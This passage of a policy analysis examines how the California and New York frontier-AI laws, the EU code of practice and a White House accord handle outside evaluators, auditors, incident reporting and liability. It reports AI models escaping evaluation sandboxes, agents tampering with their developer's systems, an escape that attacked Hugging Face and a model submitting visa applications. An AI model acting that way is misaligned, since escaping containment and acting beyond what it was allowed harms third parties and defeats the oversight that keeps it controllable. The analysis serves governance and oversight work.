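New York's RAISE Act has much the same structure. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

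Neither state imposes duties on companies simply because they are vendors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host, license or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models has duties for those models, but the law does not make it responsible for protecting a customer's weights.

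These laws can best influence vendors through the frameworks that labs publish. If Anthropic wrote its August practices into its framework, it would be legally required to follow them, and New York could fine it if it did not. But a lab can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Both states define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The known break-ins from Irregular's environments probably fit none of these definitions. OpenAI's July incident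 might fit the last one, since its agents tampered with the company's own systems, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents used deception.

A vendor can also delay a lab's report by not telling the lab about an incident. California gives a lab 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives it 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Neither period starts while only the vendor knows. Members of the public can report incidents to either state, so a vendor or victim could do this, but neither has to.

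Giving an unreleased model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment under either law, so it does not trigger a public report. Large labs must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither law specifies whether work by a vendor's staff counts as internal. This uncertainty could have applied to the work of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's labelling platforms.

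The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, even if another company owns the data centre. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A lab that signs it sets a security goal covering outside attackers and insiders. The lab's security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and checks of training data for tampering. These measures concern compute providers and labelling firms, but the lab must carry them out or write them into contracts.

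The code also requires independent outside evaluation before release. A lab can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed such an evaluation, or if the lab searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate information security. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's underlying duties apply to Meta too.

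| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, but supports binding duties in the AI Act |
| Outside evaluation | Large labs must disclose how far they used it | The same | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Normally not reportable | Normally not reportable | Reportable as a serious security breach |
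| Deadline for an initial report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's policy working group had also recommended third-party audits, but neither state's final law requires them.

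### The White House accord

The idea of an outside audit returned in September 2026 as a voluntary promise. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

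- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and help ensure that it does not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

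The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amazon and Microsoft, which host Anthropic's models, did not sign. Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which supply computing or chips to other labs, did sign, but the four layers concern a company's own models and do not require a compute provider to protect a customer's weights.

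*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told companies in October to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and this incident prompted the directive. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's vice chairs will build a system through which labs warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. It has 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

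The accord's dates came later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published on December 3.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
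| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The schedule sets no date for auditors to finish their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, a month before the standards the auditor will check are due. The board committee may also hold its first review before the auditor has anything to report. The schedule would be more useful if it set a date for a first written audit of controls that had been running for several months.

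The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord called for an outsider to assess a lab's controls, but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety". If auditors helped run the monitoring, they would later be assessing their own work.

### How an auditor can fail

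Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound because two labs could hire auditors of very different quality and both meet the same commitment.

An honest auditor can still give false reassurance. For example, its contract may cover only the lab's own sandboxes and not those that evaluators run, but readers of a favourable report might assume that it covered everything. Desai recommends that every report state its scope and limits.

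Pressure to soften findings can make a favourable report much less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious weakness, and that the auditor would find and report such a weakness 60% of the time. Suppose also that the auditor never raises a false alarm. After a favourable report, the chance of a hidden weakness is:

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

If the auditor withholds half of its findings to keep the client, the chance of a correct warning falls to 30%, and the risk remaining after a favourable report rises to about 15%. Readers who don't know about the pressure on the auditor would still think it was 9%.

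Auditors also need access to logs, safety plans and perhaps unreleased models. Someone who hacked an auditor's computers could learn where a lab's defences are weakest. If several labs hired the same firm, one security lapse there could affect them all. Auditors should therefore face the same access limits and security checks that labs should already require of evaluators.

Some independence rules exist outside the accord. Accountants who write SOC 2 reports must follow their profession's rules on independence, and accredited certification bodies have similar ones. Desai wants AI auditors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. An auditor also should not have helped design the controls it examines. This rule would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates, because an organisation that evaluates a lab's models would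 have to judge the safety of its own test environment if it were also the auditor.

Desai thinks an audit needs both technical evaluators' knowledge of how models behave and assurance firms' skill in collecting evidence and testing a company's controls. In one recent attempt to combine them, the accountants' association AICPA and AIUC, a certification body for AI agents, pair a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's technical tests, which include quarterly retesting. A lab would need a more demanding version, because a certificate for a customer-service agent would be weak evidence about an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills.

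### Who answers for a vendor's failure

Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about the incidents in Irregular's environments. Anthropic replied on August 24, but Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who led the request, called the answer insufficient in a second letter on September 2. Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions.

Casar's unanswered questions include whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual network traffic before July 23, whether either company collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. If both companies could read the logs but neither was assigned to do so, each may have assumed that the other was watching. A contract can prevent this by naming one person at each company and requiring both to confirm, before a test starts, who will watch the traffic.

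Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later the company disclosed the fourth, from January. Its September assessment included some of the experimental results he had requested. These disclosures suggest that outside questions are useful, though Anthropic had already promised to investigate further. Casar's September 15 deadline had no legal force, because an individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

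On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The models had escaped through flaws in JFrog's product, which OpenAI had chosen to rely on for containment. If the court accepts California's argument, a lab could be liable for an escape through a flaw in a supplier's product if the lab should have expected that product to fail. The case is at an early stage, and because it concerns a test that OpenAI ran itself, it may not settle who is liable when an outside evaluator builds the faulty environment.

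New York's law, by design, leaves large developers free to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A lab must still report the incident and follow its framework. But in a dispute over damages, it could blame its evaluator, while the evaluator blames the lab's prompt or model. The Act itself gives victims no right to sue, though they can still use other laws.

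The victims are in the weakest position because they have no contract with either company. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. The firm advises companies to require model providers, evaluators and sandbox suppliers to notify them when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches the companies' systems. Such a clause would help a lab's customers, but not a stranger whose website shares a name with a fictional target, so only a public duty to notify victims could protect everyone.

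The simplest rule would make the lab answer to victims and regulators for any test it commissions, then let it recover costs from a negligent evaluator. The lab chooses the evaluator, supplies the model, decides which safeguards to remove, and can usually afford to pay. The main objection is that an evaluator with no direct liability has less reason to be careful, though the lab's right to recover costs would preserve some of that incentive. A government institute that tests a model on its own initiative would need a different rule.

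### What strict terms could cost small evaluators

Strict containment terms impose large fixed costs on evaluators. A hardened sandbox and live monitoring need skilled staff whether an evaluator runs four projects a year or 40. If these cost $400,000 a year, for example, an evaluator with 40 projects would pay $10,000 per project, while one with four would pay $100,000. The small evaluator also has to pay for long escape trials, and it may have to turn down urgent work if the trials take longer than a lab's release schedule allows.

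If small evaluators leave the market, labs will lose critics and depend more on the few evaluators that remain. Irregular's mistake affected at least three labs, so a rule that made each evaluator safer could still make failures at several labs at once more likely if it left only two or three evaluators. Desai raises a related concern that small developers might be unable to afford an expensive audit, and suggests that requirements should match the risk.

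An evaluator could save money by running its tests in the lab's own sandbox. Anthropic's practices add to the incentive, because they apply in full only to partners that use the partners' own sandboxes, test software or agents. But the lab could then see the test questions, including any the evaluator wanted to hold back, and could influence the conditions of a test meant to check its work. This may be acceptable for a simple measurement of hacking ability, but it is a poor arrangement for investigating whether the lab's own safety claims are true.

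Labs could instead pay for containment without controlling the test. They could fund a shared sandbox that a government institute or non-profit maintains, give evaluators free access to well-tested monitoring software, and pay for escape trials even if the evaluator declines a fee for its findings. A flaw in a shared sandbox could affect every evaluator that uses it, so several outside groups would need to attack it regularly, and evaluators should keep a second barrier of their own.

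The strictest terms should apply to the most dangerous access. An evaluator that questions a released model through the ordinary service, with safeguards on, needs little more than a secure login. Even a small evaluator should meet every containment rule if it tells an unreleased model without safeguards to hack a network, because the people at risk never agreed to the test. Terms that restrict what an evaluator may publish, or make it pay unlimited damages, are harder to justify. They do little to contain a model, and an evaluator that fears a ruinous claim has a reason to delay reporting its own mistake.
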